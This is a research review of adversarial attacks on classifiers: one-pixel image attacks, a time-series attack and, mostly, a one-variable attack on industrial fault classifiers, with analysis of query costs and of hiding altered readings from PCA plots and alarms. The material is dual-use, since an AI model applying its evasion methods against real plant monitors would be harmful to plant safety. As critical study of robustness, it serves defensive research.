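Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over its input. A 3-by-3 filter computes a weighted sum of nine neighbouring values, so one altered pixel affects nine positions in the layer's output. After a second such layer it can affect a 5-by-5 area, and after a third a 7-by-7 area. At that rate, a change near the centre reaches all of a 32-by-32 image after 16 layers, or sooner if the network shrinks the image between layers.

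Vargas and Su made this spread visible with propagation maps. They passed the original and the altered image through a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, and subtracted the two outputs of each layer. A layer has many filters, each with its own output map, so they took either the largest difference at each position or the average over all the filters:

PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ)

FMᵢ,ₖ is the output of filter k in layer i for the original image, and the version marked "adv" is the same filter's output for the altered image. In one successful attack, the difference between the two began as a small spot and strongly affected more than a quarter of the map by the last layer. In places it was close to the largest value that the original image produced there.

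A disturbance can spread widely without changing the label. Vargas and Su also mapped failed attacks. In one, the disturbance had almost disappeared by the last layer. In another, it spread as strongly as in the successful attack, and confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%, but the label didn't change. In a third, it also spread strongly, but confidence in "airplane" fell only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks looked much alike, except that the failed changes tended to lie farther from the centre of the image. Propagation maps therefore help explain how one pixel can influence the output, but don't predict which pixels will change the label.

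Vargas and Su then tested how much the exact position matters. They took each successful attack and made the same change at a different pixel. At a randomly chosen pixel, the change still worked in 4.9% of cases on LeNet, a small early network, and in 3.1% on ResNet. At one of the eight adjacent pixels, it worked in 33.1% of cases on LeNet and 31.3% on ResNet.

They explain this by receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed into each position of a layer. Neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, so a change moved by one pixel has a similar effect inside the network. About two thirds of the attacks failed after moving by a single pixel, so their conclusion that the neighbours are "equally vulnerable" is too strong. But a neighbour was still six to ten times as likely to work as a random pixel.

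This explanation doesn't apply well to a plant's measurements. In a list of 52 process variables, the seventh and eighth may be a flow and a liquid level, and their order in the list is arbitrary. A multilayer perceptron has no sliding filters and can give every variable its own weights. A temporal convolutional network slides filters along the time axis, so a false reading at one time step could plausibly have much the same effect one step later, but the spread from one sensor to another would have a different cause.

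### Finding all the vulnerable pixels

Differential evolution tends to gather its candidates around the best pixel it has found. That suits an attacker who needs only one success, but it reveals little about how many weak points an image has. Zhao and colleagues changed the fitness calculation in their Vulnerable Region Discovery Attack, or VrdAttack, so that candidates close to each other are penalised:

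F′ᵢ = Fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ), where sh(d) = 1 − d/γ if d < γ, and 0 otherwise

Fᵢ is the ordinary fitness of candidate i, and dᵢⱼ is its distance from candidate j. The radius γ is 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. Suppose a candidate with fitness 0.9 has only one neighbour within the radius, one pixel away. Its own distance of 0 contributes 1 to the sum and the neighbour contributes 0.75, so its fitness drops to 0.9/1.75 ≈ 0.51. An isolated candidate with fitness 0.6 stays at 0.6 and now ranks higher. In each generation, the attack pools parents and children and discards the worse half, but it always keeps the candidate with the highest ordinary fitness.

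On ResNet18, VrdAttack found an average of 37.3 vulnerable pixels in each image it attacked successfully, compared with 1.3 for ten runs of the original attack combined. It took 4.6 seconds per image instead of 42, but its success rate was only slightly higher, at 28.4% instead of 27.2%. Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that visits every pixel in turn and briefly optimises its colour, which succeeded on 28.5% of images. The three methods' success rates were just as close on the other two networks. This agreement suggests that the remaining images mostly have no single pixel that could change the label, at least on these networks, although Su and colleagues had expected longer searches to raise success rates.

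In 60.6% to 67.1% of the vulnerable images, depending on the network, at least one vulnerable pixel lay in the background. Changing a background pixel could, for example, make a network classify a ship as an airplane. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because many ship pictures contain sky. Changing a pixel on the object lowered the network's confidence more than changing one in the background.

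The networks also had different weak points. All three were vulnerable on the same image in only 9.8% of cases, and only 1.2% of the vulnerable pixels were common to all three. An attacker who found a pixel using a substitute network and then changed the same pixel against the real one would rarely succeed. One-pixel changes therefore seem to transfer less easily than changes to every variable, which can work well across fault classifiers.

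Larger photographs were harder to attack. On ImageNet, VrdAttack fooled AlexNet on 11.7% of correctly labelled images and ResNet50 on 10.7%. Targeted attacks succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts, always between related classes such as two breeds of dog. On CIFAR-10, training ResNet18 against attacks that change every pixel slightly reduced the success rate from 28.4% to 14.0% or 9.7%.

All these tests used everyday photographs. Industrial inspection cameras usually take pictures much larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so the ImageNet results are probably the closer comparison. They are still a rough guide, because a network that separates sound products from defective ones has two labels instead of 1,000, and a real defect may be only a few pixels wide.

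### Smaller changes and other kinds of data

A single pixel that differs strongly from its surroundings can be conspicuous. In their 2018 follow-up, Su, Vargas and Sakurai let the attack change five pixels and added a penalty for the total change to the fitness function. The attack succeeded on 61.28% to 78.24% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the one-pixel rates on the Kaggle set, while the average change fell to about 19 colour levels per channel in each pixel. Even the sum over all five pixels, about 97 levels per channel, is smaller than the average of at least 123 in the one-pixel attack. An attacker restricted to one variable can't spread the change over several variables in this way.

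Differential evolution carries over easily to sensor data because it does not use the two-dimensional layout of an image. Chen and colleagues adapted it in the n-Values Time Series Attack (nVITA), which targets networks that forecast future values from a window of past ones. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how nVITA represents each change by three numbers: the time step, the variable and the size of the change. With n = 1, the attack alters one reading in one window, which is the closest counterpart to a one-pixel attack in time series data. A forecast has no label to flip, so the fitness function measures how far the prediction moves. For untargeted attacks, this is the mean squared error.

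Xiao and colleagues note that nVITA may need thousands of iterations to achieve a high success rate, and that the number of queries rises quickly as n grows. They therefore collected adversarial examples that nVITA had produced and trained a small convolutional network on them to predict which time steps are sensitive and how to change them. Once trained, the network proposes changes without running a new search for every window. They report that it performs comparably to nVITA with far fewer queries to the target.

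A sample that covers a single moment has only one value per variable, so the search can be even simpler. An attacker could change 52 variables one at a time, trying 100 values for each, in 5,200 queries, about an eighth as many as a full one-pixel run uses.

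## The one-variable attack on industrial fault classifiers

Zhuo, Shardt and Ge ran a search of this kind on fault classifiers and named it the One-Variable Attack (OVA). They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial attacks and defences for industrial fault classification. They changed only one variable partly because they thought an attacker was more likely to tamper with one sensor than with several at once. Testing each variable separately also shows how a classifier's decision regions lie along each axis.

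The attack succeeds if changing one variable by at most ε alters the label. It has no objective to maximise, whereas the one-pixel attack uses a fitness function to rank candidates. The task becomes an optimisation when the attacker looks for the smallest ε that works, as Zhuo and colleagues did to compare variables and faults.

### How the search works

Zhuo and colleagues trained several classifiers and attacked the one that generalised best on the test set. That classifier's clean accuracy may be slightly overstated because they used the same samples to select it and to test it. They kept only the test samples that the classifier labelled correctly.

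For each of these samples, the attacker goes through the variables in a set order, changing one at a time and keeping the rest at their original values. Zhuo and colleagues used the same random order throughout to measure the success rates. They also devised an order that makes the altered samples harder to spot in plots of the data. The order affects which variable that works the attacker finds first, but not whether one exists.

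To measure the smallest successful change, they tested 28 values of ε: every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.2, then every tenth from 0.3 to 1. They spaced the small values more closely because the success rate rose fastest there. If the attacker tries each size upwards and downwards on all 52 variables of a Tennessee Eastman sample, the search costs at most

28 × 2 × 52 = 2,912 queries

The real number is lower than 2,912 because many of these changes would take a variable outside its range. For instance, a variable at 0.3 can rise by at most 0.7 and fall by at most 0.3, which leaves 46 changes to try instead of 56.

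The coarse spacing above 0.2 can make the search overestimate the smallest successful change and miss some vulnerable samples, but it can't produce false successes. For example, if moving a variable causes a wrong label only between 0.31 and 0.38, an attacker who tries just 0.3 and 0.4 will miss it.

### What "black-box" covers

Zhuo and colleagues call their attack black-box, a term that covers attackers with very different resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that some such attackers can make only a limited number of queries and some have the training data.

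The one-variable search needs only the predicted label, because it only checks whether that label changes. The probabilities are used only to report how confident the wrong answers are. Carlini and colleagues note that label-only attacks usually need far more queries than others, but there are few enough single-variable changes that an attacker can try them. The search also works on a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which has no useful gradient.

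To run this search, the attacker still needs to know the whole sample, because the effect of changing one variable depends on the other 51. Someone who can falsify one thermometer but can't see the rest of the plant's data could not do it. The attacker must also know how the plant's software scales each reading and be able to query the classifier, or a faithful copy of it, thousands of times.

### Success rates and what they leave standing

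Zhuo and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier on each dataset. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the size of the test sets.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Samples available to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman, deep network | 75.8% | 81.7% | about 2,500 |
| Tennessee Eastman, k-nearest neighbours | 57.4% | 62.0% | about 1,900 |
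| Tennessee Eastman, support vector machine | 56.2% | 54.0% | about 1,850 |
| Steel Plates, deep network | 78.4% | 85.6% | about 460 |
| Steel Plates, k-nearest neighbours | 68.6% | 70.9% | about 400 |
| Steel Plates, support vector machine | 69.1% | 69.5% | about 400 |

On Tennessee Eastman, the attack succeeded on 36.5% of the deep network's correctly labelled samples at 10% distortion and on 62.6% at 20%. The network's robust accuracy was therefore

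75.8% × (1 − 0.365) ≈ 48% at 10% distortion

75.8% × (1 − 0.626) ≈ 28% at 20% distortion

Zhuo and colleagues write in their conclusion that 10% distortion disturbed 36.5% of the samples. This is 36.5% of the attacked samples, or about 28% of the whole test set.

These rates come from about 2,500 attacked samples, so random sampling shifts them by only about two percentage points either way. Retraining the network or splitting the training and test data differently could change them more.

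These rates came from small changes, since a 10% distortion moves a scaled variable by at most 0.1. In one example from Zhuo and colleagues, the network correctly labelled a sample of fault 6, but after variable 20 was changed by 10%, it labelled the sample as fault 17 with close to 100% confidence.

The rates assume that the attacker can choose a different variable for every sample. An attacker who controls only one particular sensor may succeed much less often. At 10% distortion, a variable's success rate would be 36.5% if it accounted for every success, but only 0.7% if the successes were spread evenly over all 52 variables without overlap.

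### The three classifiers compared

The attack succeeded most often against the deep network, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute mainly to the network's depth, since each layer can amplify a small change. The two older models were somewhat more robust, but the attack also succeeded against them, especially at high distortion.

For k-nearest neighbours, a short calculation shows why small changes have a limited effect. The label depends on which training samples are closest. Let D(t) and D(u) be the squared Euclidean distances from the attacked sample to two training samples t and u, with t the closer one. If variable i changes by δ, u becomes the closer one when

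2δ(uᵢ − tᵢ) > D(u) − D(t)

All values lie between 0 and 1, so uᵢ − tᵢ is at most 1. A change of 0.1 can therefore reverse the order only if the squared distances differ by less than 0.2. Even then, one reversal may not change the majority among the neighbours.

The success rates also make the weaker models look more robust than they are. The deep network's test accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher than that of k-nearest neighbours, and many of the extra samples it labelled correctly are probably difficult ones close to a decision boundary. Those samples could count as successful attacks against the deep network, but not against a model that had already mislabelled them.

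Robust accuracy accounts for this. At 10% distortion, the deep network still labelled 48% of the test samples correctly. K-nearest neighbours starts from 57.4%, so it would fall below 48% if the attack succeeded on more than about 16% of its samples. For the support vector machine, the threshold is about 14%. An attack can therefore succeed much less often against another model than against the deep network and still leave that model with fewer correct answers.

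The deep network was also more confident in its wrong labels in most of the tests, while k-nearest neighbours and the support vector machine gave theirs an average probability close to 50%. An operator who distrusts any label with a probability below 60% would therefore catch more of the successful attacks on these two models than on the deep network, but would also reject many of their correct labels, since their mean confidence on clean Tennessee Eastman data was only 62.0% and 54.0%. On Steel Plates at distortions below 20%, the support vector machine was more confident in its wrong labels than the deep network, although the attack succeeded on very few samples there.

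All three classifiers were more vulnerable on Tennessee Eastman than on Steel Plates. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' higher accuracy on Steel Plates. That is plausible for the older models, whose accuracy was 11 to 13 percentage points higher there, but the deep network's was only 2.6 points higher. The attacker also has fewer options on Steel Plates, with 27 variables instead of 52 and 6 wrong labels instead of 21. And if a few very large defects widen the range of a feature such as area, most plates have scaled values near 0, which a 10% distortion hardly changes.

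### One variable against FGSM and PGD

Zhuo and colleagues compared the one-variable attack with FGSM and PGD at equal l2 size. They report that its success rate came close to PGD's on Tennessee Eastman and exceeded PGD's on Steel Plates.

A one-variable attack can't truly be stronger than an attack that may change everything within the same l2 distance, because the l2 attacker could make exactly the same change. Write S₁(r) for the highest possible success rate with one variable and a budget of r, and S₂(r) for the highest possible rate with all variables and an l2 budget of r. Then

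S₁(r) ≤ S₂(r) for every r

The published rates give a lower bound on S₂. A distortion of 10% never exceeds a shift of 0.1, so an ideal l2 attack on the Tennessee Eastman network must succeed on at least 36.5% of the samples with a budget of 0.1 and at least 62.6% with a budget of 0.2.

So where PGD scored lower than the one-variable attack, it missed adversarial examples within its l2 limit. This assumes that the limit applied to each sample separately. It would not hold if the attacks were matched only on average distance, because they could then change the same sample by different amounts.

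### Why PGD may have fallen short

The kind of step may explain much of the result. Mądry and colleagues designed their experiments for an l-infinity limit. Under an l2 limit, equal steps waste much of the budget on variables that hardly matter. The best small step under an l2 limit follows the gradient g itself:

η = r · g / ‖g‖₂

For the gradient (0.2, −5, 0.01) from the earlier example and an l2 budget of 0.1, equal-sized steps move each variable by about 0.058 and raise the loss by about 0.30, to a first approximation. Changing only the second variable raises the loss by 0.50. The best l2 step also raises it by 0.50, because it puts nearly the whole budget into the second variable.

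The length of the input also matters. The next table shows how far a linear classifier's score moves for an l2 budget of 0.1 when one weight is 4 and all the others are 0.5. The two input lengths match the number of variables in each of the two datasets, but the weights are invented.

| Input | One variable | Equal steps on all variables | Best l2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 variables | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
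| 27 variables | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The one-variable attack is about as strong as equal steps with 52 variables and stronger with 27. This matches the pattern reported on Tennessee Eastman and Steel Plates, although the best l2 change is stronger than both in each row. The match doesn't prove that PGD used equal steps. The article's description of the comparison omits the step rule, the step size and the number of steps and restarts, any of which could have weakened PGD.

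For example, ten steps of 0.005 move each variable by at most 0.05, which over 52 variables gives an l2 distance of at most 0.36. If the comparison allowed larger distances, PGD would stop improving at 0.36 while the one-variable attack kept improving. PGD without restarts also makes only one attempt, whereas the one-variable attacker makes a separate attempt for every variable in each direction.

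The gradients may also have been misleading. When a white-box attack does worse than one that uses no gradients, Carlini and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist near a sample but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them. Defences often cause gradient masking. Zhuo and colleagues had not yet added a defence to these networks, but an undefended network can have the same problem if it gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

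Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that could separate these explanations:

- double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises;
- vary the step size and start from random points;
- increase the budget until the attack succeeds on every sample;
- compare the attacks sample by sample, since averages can hide cases where only the gradient-free attack works.

Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD on small pictures of clothing, reports the kind of detail needed to judge a PGD test. The attack used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, with a random start and three restarts, and the worst result for each image was counted. The loss levelled off before the last step. Carlini and colleagues also suggest starting from Carlini and Wagner's attack for l2 and from Mądry and colleagues' form of PGD for l-infinity. A simpler repair would be to start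 an l2 search at the best one-variable change and keep the best point found, which could never do worse than the one-variable attack.

The comparison with FGSM is a less demanding test. Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong test of robustness. In a later benchmark on Tennessee Eastman, reported in *Attack and Defense*, Zhuo, Yin and Ge (2022) found that a black-box attack also came close to white-box FGSM against fault classifiers, so this result is not unique to single-variable attacks.

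The one-variable attack did not make the classifiers more confident in their wrong labels than FGSM or PGD did. This is unsurprising if the attacker stops as soon as the label changes, because the altered sample then lies just beyond the decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes.

The success rates of the one-variable attack don't depend on how well PGD ran, because each success is an altered sample that the network mislabels. The results support the claim that limiting an attacker to one variable gives these networks little protection, but not the claim that changing one variable is more effective than changing many.

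### Weak and resistant variables

Zhuo and colleagues then tested the deep network on Tennessee Eastman, examining every variable of every correctly labelled sample. For each fault and variable, they averaged the smallest changes that altered the label. They also recorded how often a change succeeded when the variable could move by up to 0.1 and when it could move across its whole range.

Variables 17 and 48 were the easiest to exploit, while 3 and 26 were among the most resistant. The numbering starts at 0, so variable 17 is the eighteenth in the list. If the list follows the dataset's usual order, with the 41 process measurements before the 11 manipulated variables, variable 48 is a control signal, not a sensor reading.

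The average smallest change can mislead because it covers only the samples where changing the variable alters the label, and it is undefined for a variable that never does so. Suppose attacks on one variable succeed on 2 samples out of 100 with an average change of 0.05, and attacks on another succeed on 90 out of 100 with an average change of 0.15. The first variable looks more vulnerable by average change, but the second gives an attacker far more opportunities. Zhuo and colleagues therefore report success rates alongside the averages. Across faults and variables, smaller changes mostly went with higher success rates.

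On average, the network's loss also had a much steeper gradient along the same variables, 17 and 48, than along the others. For fault 5, Zhuo and colleagues plotted the loss against variables 2 and 48. The loss was almost flat along variable 2, and the gradient along variable 48 was about ten times as large. Because gradients are reliable only for small changes, they explain the results at a limit of 0.1 better than those with no limit.

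### Asymmetric pairs of faults

Attack success varied as much between faults as between variables. Fault 7 was the most robust, and faults 15, 16 and 21 were the easiest to attack. Zhuo and colleagues also recorded which wrong label each attack produced. Attacks could most easily make the network output fault 10 or 11, and they seldom produced fault 5 or 6.

Only a few pairs of faults were equally easy to change in both directions, even though the distance between two faults is the same both ways. Changing fault 21 into fault 20 or 17 was much easier than the reverse, and so was changing fault 5 into fault 12.

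An attacker has to move a sample into the other label's decision region, and the distance this takes can differ by direction, even though distances between samples are symmetric. For example, a classifier with one variable might output A below 0.3 and B above it. If the samples of A lie around 0.28 and those of B around 0.8, a change of just over 0.02 turns A into B. The reverse takes more than 0.5, because B's samples occupy only a small part of its large region, far from the boundary.

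To explain the results for faults 20 and 21, Zhuo and colleagues plotted the decision regions for variables 0 and 46 while holding the other variables at their average for the fault concerned. The fault 21 samples lay in a narrow region close to the fault 20 region, and moving them along either axis led to at least three wrong labels. The fault 20 samples lay in a wider region that didn't touch the fault 21 region in this part of the space. The two regions meet only where the other variables have different values.

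### Fault 4 and fault 11

Fault 4 was hard to turn into most other faults, but the overall success rate of attacks on it was not especially low. Fault 11 accounted for 68.55% of the outcomes. When a variable could move across its whole range, an average of 30.98 variables per sample could each turn fault 4 into fault 11 on their own. That is about 60% of the variables, whether the total is the 50 that Zhuo and colleagues give here or the 52 in their description of the dataset.

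They also plotted the decision regions around fault 4 for four different pairs of variables. In all four plots, the region of fault 11 closely surrounded that of fault 4. They suggest that the same is true in much of the full space. Four plots are weak evidence for this, because 52 variables form 1,326 pairs and the plotted regions change with the values of the variables held fixed. The count of 31 variables is better evidence, since it comes from moving real samples along each axis without fixing any variable at its average.

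A likely reason is that faults 4 and 11 both disturb the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Downs and Vogel describe fault 4 as a sudden step in this temperature and fault 11 as random variation in it. The difference shows over time, but each sample in this study covers one moment. The random variation will sometimes pass through the temperature that the step produces, so the two faults can give nearly identical samples. Samples from the step would form a compact group, with samples from the random variation scattered around it.

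Faults 5 and 12 form the same kind of pair, with a step and a random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. Again, the attack works more easily from the step to the variation than the other way. This interpretation assumes that Zhuo and colleagues kept the original fault numbers, and testing it would require repeating the attack on samples that cover a stretch of time.

It also affects how serious the errors are. An operator who reads "fault 11" when the true fault is 4 would still look at the reactor's cooling water.

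### Faults the network already found difficult

The ranking of faults may only reflect which faults the network classifies badly. Zhuo and colleagues report that the robust faults had the highest accuracy on clean test data and the fragile ones the lowest. The network was also very confident about fault 7 and less so about the fragile faults. In their explanation, difficult faults have small decision regions, so their samples lie close to a boundary.

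This explains the ranking, but it also means that most of the ranking was visible before any attack. The success rate can exaggerate the difference, as two hypothetical faults show.

| | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Accuracy under attack | Loss caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault P | 95% | 20% | 76% | 19 points |
| Fault Q | 40% | 80% | 8% | 32 points |

The success rate is four times as high for Q, but the attack removes less than twice as many correct labels because the network already misclassified 60% of Q's samples before the attack. The figures for difficult faults also come from fewer samples. Each class has about 150 test samples, so a fault with 40% accuracy has only about 60 correctly classified samples to attack.

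The gradients don't provide independent evidence about the faults either. For a network with the usual cross-entropy loss and only two labels, the gradient is

∇ₓL = (1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_right)

where p is the probability of the correct label and the z's are the scores before softmax. When p is 0.6, the factor in front is 0.4; when p is 0.99, it is 0.01. The loss gradient is then 40 times as large for the uncertain sample, even if the scores respond equally to the inputs. Zhuo and colleagues observe that gradients are higher near decision boundaries, and part of that follows from this factor alone.

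This problem doesn't affect comparisons between variables, because the factor is the same for every variable of a given sample. These comparisons also use the same samples for each variable, so a difference in clean accuracy can't explain why variable 48 is weaker than variable 3. Low accuracy alone also doesn't explain why some pairs are so much easier in one direction than the other. The objection therefore applies mainly to the ranking of faults. Comparing samples from different faults that the network classified with the same confidence would show whether any of that ranking remains.

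Even if a better classifier removed the vulnerability, the weak faults would matter in practice, because industrial classifiers are often imperfect. *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* describes scarce and poor-quality data as common in industry and a threat to deep networks' performance. A better classifier might move more samples away from the decision boundaries, but the vulnerability analysis covers only one deep network on one dataset. Pozdnyakov and colleagues' tests on more accurate networks show that higher clean accuracy doesn't prevent attacks in general, but they don't show how many samples would be misclassified after a change in one variable.

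## Whether a one-sensor change is feasible and stays hidden

Zhuo and colleagues ran their attack on recorded data. To apply it to a working plant, they imagine an intruder who adds a small offset to one sensor, such as a thermometer, so that the fault classifier outputs the wrong fault. This scenario assumes that a single sensor is easier to tamper with than several, that the attacker can query the classifier or a copy of it, and that nobody notices the change. Zhuo and colleagues accept the first two assumptions without testing them. For the third, they tested only whether someone looking at a plot would notice the change.

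### One sensor or several

One sensor is easier to tamper with than several if the attacker has to handle each instrument by hand. The advantage shrinks if the attacker alters readings on their way to the control system. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on intrusion detectors for industrial plants, assumes an attacker of this kind, for whom a second false reading would probably take little more effort than the first.

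Ghosh and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't directly change commands to valves and pumps. Changing them often takes a deeper intrusion into the control logic, and many of these commands are only "on" or "off". Variable 48, one of the two weakest in the one-variable study, is probably a control signal, which an attacker limited to sensors could not change.

Tampering with one sensor may also change several variables. *Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that diagnose a ventilator motor from seven features. A single device supplies five of them, the temperature and four measures of vibration. One of the four is the crest factor, which is the peak acceleration divided by the root-mean-square acceleration. If the peak rises from 6 to 8 m/s² while the root mean square stays at 2 m/s², the crest factor rises from 3 to 4. An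 attacker could therefore change the peak alone by editing the table of features, but not by tampering with the sensor.

### What the attacker has to know

The one-variable search can take up to 2,912 queries for a single sample. An attacker who can reach the classifier only through the plant's data stream therefore needs a copy of it to query elsewhere. At one sample a minute, the rate at which Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues logged their motor, a search through that stream would last up to two days, and the plant would be in a different state long before it ended.

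An insider might have a copy of the model. An outsider would have to train a substitute, which in the threat model of Ghosh and colleagues requires data statistically similar to the original training data. Many earlier studies assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its data processing, which Ghosh and colleagues write is rarely realistic in a plant. Their attacker sees only whether the detector raises an alert and has to work out even the length of the detector's time window.

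A substitute model may not be good enough for a one-variable attack, since different image networks rarely shared the same vulnerable pixels. Zhuo and colleagues attacked each classifier directly, so we don't yet know whether one-variable changes transfer between models.

Other recent threat models more often assume that the attacker knows the process than that the attacker can access the model. The attacker in *RISK* (2026), a framework for auditing control systems, has no physical access and can't alter the control logic or the detectors, but understands the process from public information and reconnaissance. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), the attacker knows which features a detector uses but only corrupts its training data and never interacts with the running detector. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable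 Alarm Budget*, ranks attackers by whether they know only the usual range of each reading or also the physics that links the readings. None of these attackers queries the detector, and Blakely says an attacker who did would be stronger than any he tested.

### Hidden in a plot

People can't visualise 52 dimensions, so engineers often project samples onto two or three and plot the result. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and each coordinate in the plot is a weighted sum of the variables. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sample into a few numbers and reconstructs the sample from them, can also provide the coordinates. An altered sample that lands far from the other points would stand out.

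Zhuo and colleagues avoid this by choosing the order in which the attack tries the variables. They write the projection as z = F(x), compute its Jacobian and, for each variable j, add up the absolute values of the entries over the two or three plotted coordinates:

vⱼ = Σᵢ |∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ|

The attack starts with the variable that has the smallest v. Here v is the Jacobian of the projection, not the classifier's Jacobian used in saliency maps, so a variable with a small v has little effect on the plot. To compute v, the attacker has to know which projection the engineers use.

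Suppose a three-dimensional PCA plot gives variable A the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and variable B the weights 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The weights sum to v = 0.9 for A and v = 0.04 for B, so the attack tries B first. A change of 0.4 in A moves the point by 0.4 × √0.35 ≈ 0.24, while the same change in B moves it by about 0.01.

Zhuo and colleagues compared this order with a random one by attacking the deep network and projecting the samples onto three dimensions. The table gives the average straight-line distance between the original and altered samples in that projection.

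| Dataset and projection | Random order | Jacobian order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman, PCA | 0.1095 | 0.0068 | 16 |
| Tennessee Eastman, autoencoder | 0.1725 | 0.0702 | 2.5 |
| Steel Plates, PCA | 0.1356 | 0.0203 | 6.7 |
| Steel Plates, autoencoder | 0.3521 | 0.1342 | 2.6 |

The ordering works much better against PCA than against an autoencoder, probably because PCA is linear and its Jacobian is the same everywhere. An autoencoder's Jacobian varies with the input, so a variable that barely moves the point when the change is small may move it a long way when the change is large.

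These tests did not limit distortion, so the attacked variable could move across its whole range. The point on the plot does not move because the plot gives that variable almost no weight. A simple chart of the variable over time could still show an obvious jump.

### Hidden from an alarm

Process industries have used PCA for decades, both for plots and for automatic monitoring. Blakely describes the usual procedure, in which software first fits the projection to data from normal operation. For each new sample, the software then checks whether the projected point lies in the usual region and measures the squared prediction error, which is the squared distance between the sample and its reconstruction from the projection.

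The squared prediction error is a problem for the Jacobian order. PCA's directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so a change of δ in variable j splits into two parts:

δ² = δ² Σₖ wₖⱼ² + δ² (1 − Σₖ wₖⱼ²)

The w's are the variable's weights in the projection. The first term is the part of the change that appears in the plot, and the second is the part that the projection leaves out. In the example, the second part is 65% of the total for variable A and 99.94% for variable B. The ordering thus keeps the change out of the plot by putting almost all of it where the squared prediction error can detect it.

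This doesn't guarantee an alarm, because the change may be too small to exceed the limit or may partly cancel a deviation already in the sample. A monitor also usually keeps more directions than a plot shows, so some of the change may appear in those instead. Zhuo and colleagues call their one-variable attacks undetectable, but they didn't run a monitor of this kind on the altered samples.

The simplest automatic check is a limit alarm on each reading. The one-variable attack keeps every scaled value between 0 and 1, so an alarm set at the lowest and highest values in the dataset would never go off. But the dataset includes faults, and a plant may set its alarms closer to normal operation.

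Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility. He altered recorded data from normal operation in up to nine ways, such as sensor drift and the replay of old readings. At his second level of severity, the changes go well beyond normal operation but stay within each reading's permitted range, so they don't trigger a limit alarm. He set the detectors to raise false alarms on 0.1% of normal data, which would be one or two a day at one sample a minute.

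On the Tennessee Eastman simulator, the classical detectors achieved a detection rate of 1.00 on six of seven disturbances, while the neural ones reached at least 0.89 on only two. On the real plant's data, the rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and disturbance, and the neural detectors performed worst. A one-sensor change that a monitor would catch on the simulator might therefore get past the same kind of monitor in a real plant. Blakely's disturbances were also easier to detect than an optimised attack, because he did not design them to evade any particular detector. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that attackers can falsify data to hide ongoing attacks from learned anomaly detectors.

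### Plausible beside the other sensors

A false reading can trigger no alarm and still contradict readings from other sensors. For example, a tank has a floor area of 4 m², and its flow meters read 10 m³ an hour both in and out. If the level reading rises by half a metre in an hour, 2 m³ more must have flowed in than out. The flow meters show no such difference, so comparing the three readings reveals that one of them is wrong.

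Measurement error can hide small changes. If each flow meter may be wrong by 2%, the net flow is uncertain by up to 0.4 m³ an hour, and a false rise in level of up to 0.1 m in the first hour is consistent with the flow readings. How far an attacker can change one sensor's reading without contradicting the others depends on how closely the physics ties that sensor to them and how accurate they are.

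Ghosh and colleagues require their attacker to respect physical relationships between readings, for example by making a tank's level rise when its inflow does. They also require successive time windows to agree wherever they overlap. Two of Blakely's disturbances change several channels at once. One moves several thermocouple readings together to keep the spatial pattern plausible, and the other moves linked readings together to preserve the physical relations between them. Changing only one sensor may therefore be easier, but it makes the attack harder to hide, because the fewer readings the attacker changes, the harder it is to keep them all consistent.

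*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) reports that when a detector used a single feature, it was sometimes impossible to create an adversarial input that preserved the attack's intended effect on a water plant. The tests covered only the attacks in one dataset.

### When the controller reads the same sensor

Many sensors in a plant also feed a controller, which adjusts valves or pumps to keep a reading at its target. The Tennessee Eastman process can't run without such feedback because it is unstable on its own, as *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) notes. A falsified sensor reading may therefore cause the controller to change the physical process.

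Suppose a controller holds a reactor at 120.5 °C by adjusting a cooling valve, and each extra percentage point of valve opening cools the reactor by 0.25 °C. An attacker adds 1 °C to the temperature reading. Like many real controllers, this one adjusts the valve until the reading returns to 120.5 °C.

| | Before | Just after the change | Once the plant has settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True temperature | 120.5 °C | 120.5 °C | 119.5 °C |
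| Temperature reading | 120.5 °C | 121.5 °C | 120.5 °C |
| Valve opening | 40% | 40% | 44% |

Immediately after the change, the classifier receives a sample with only one altered variable. Later, the falsified reading returns to its original value, but the valve position has changed, as has anything else that depends on the reactor's true temperature, such as its pressure. The attacker chose the offset for its effect on the earlier sample. The classifier may also mislabel the new sample, but the one-variable search did not test it.

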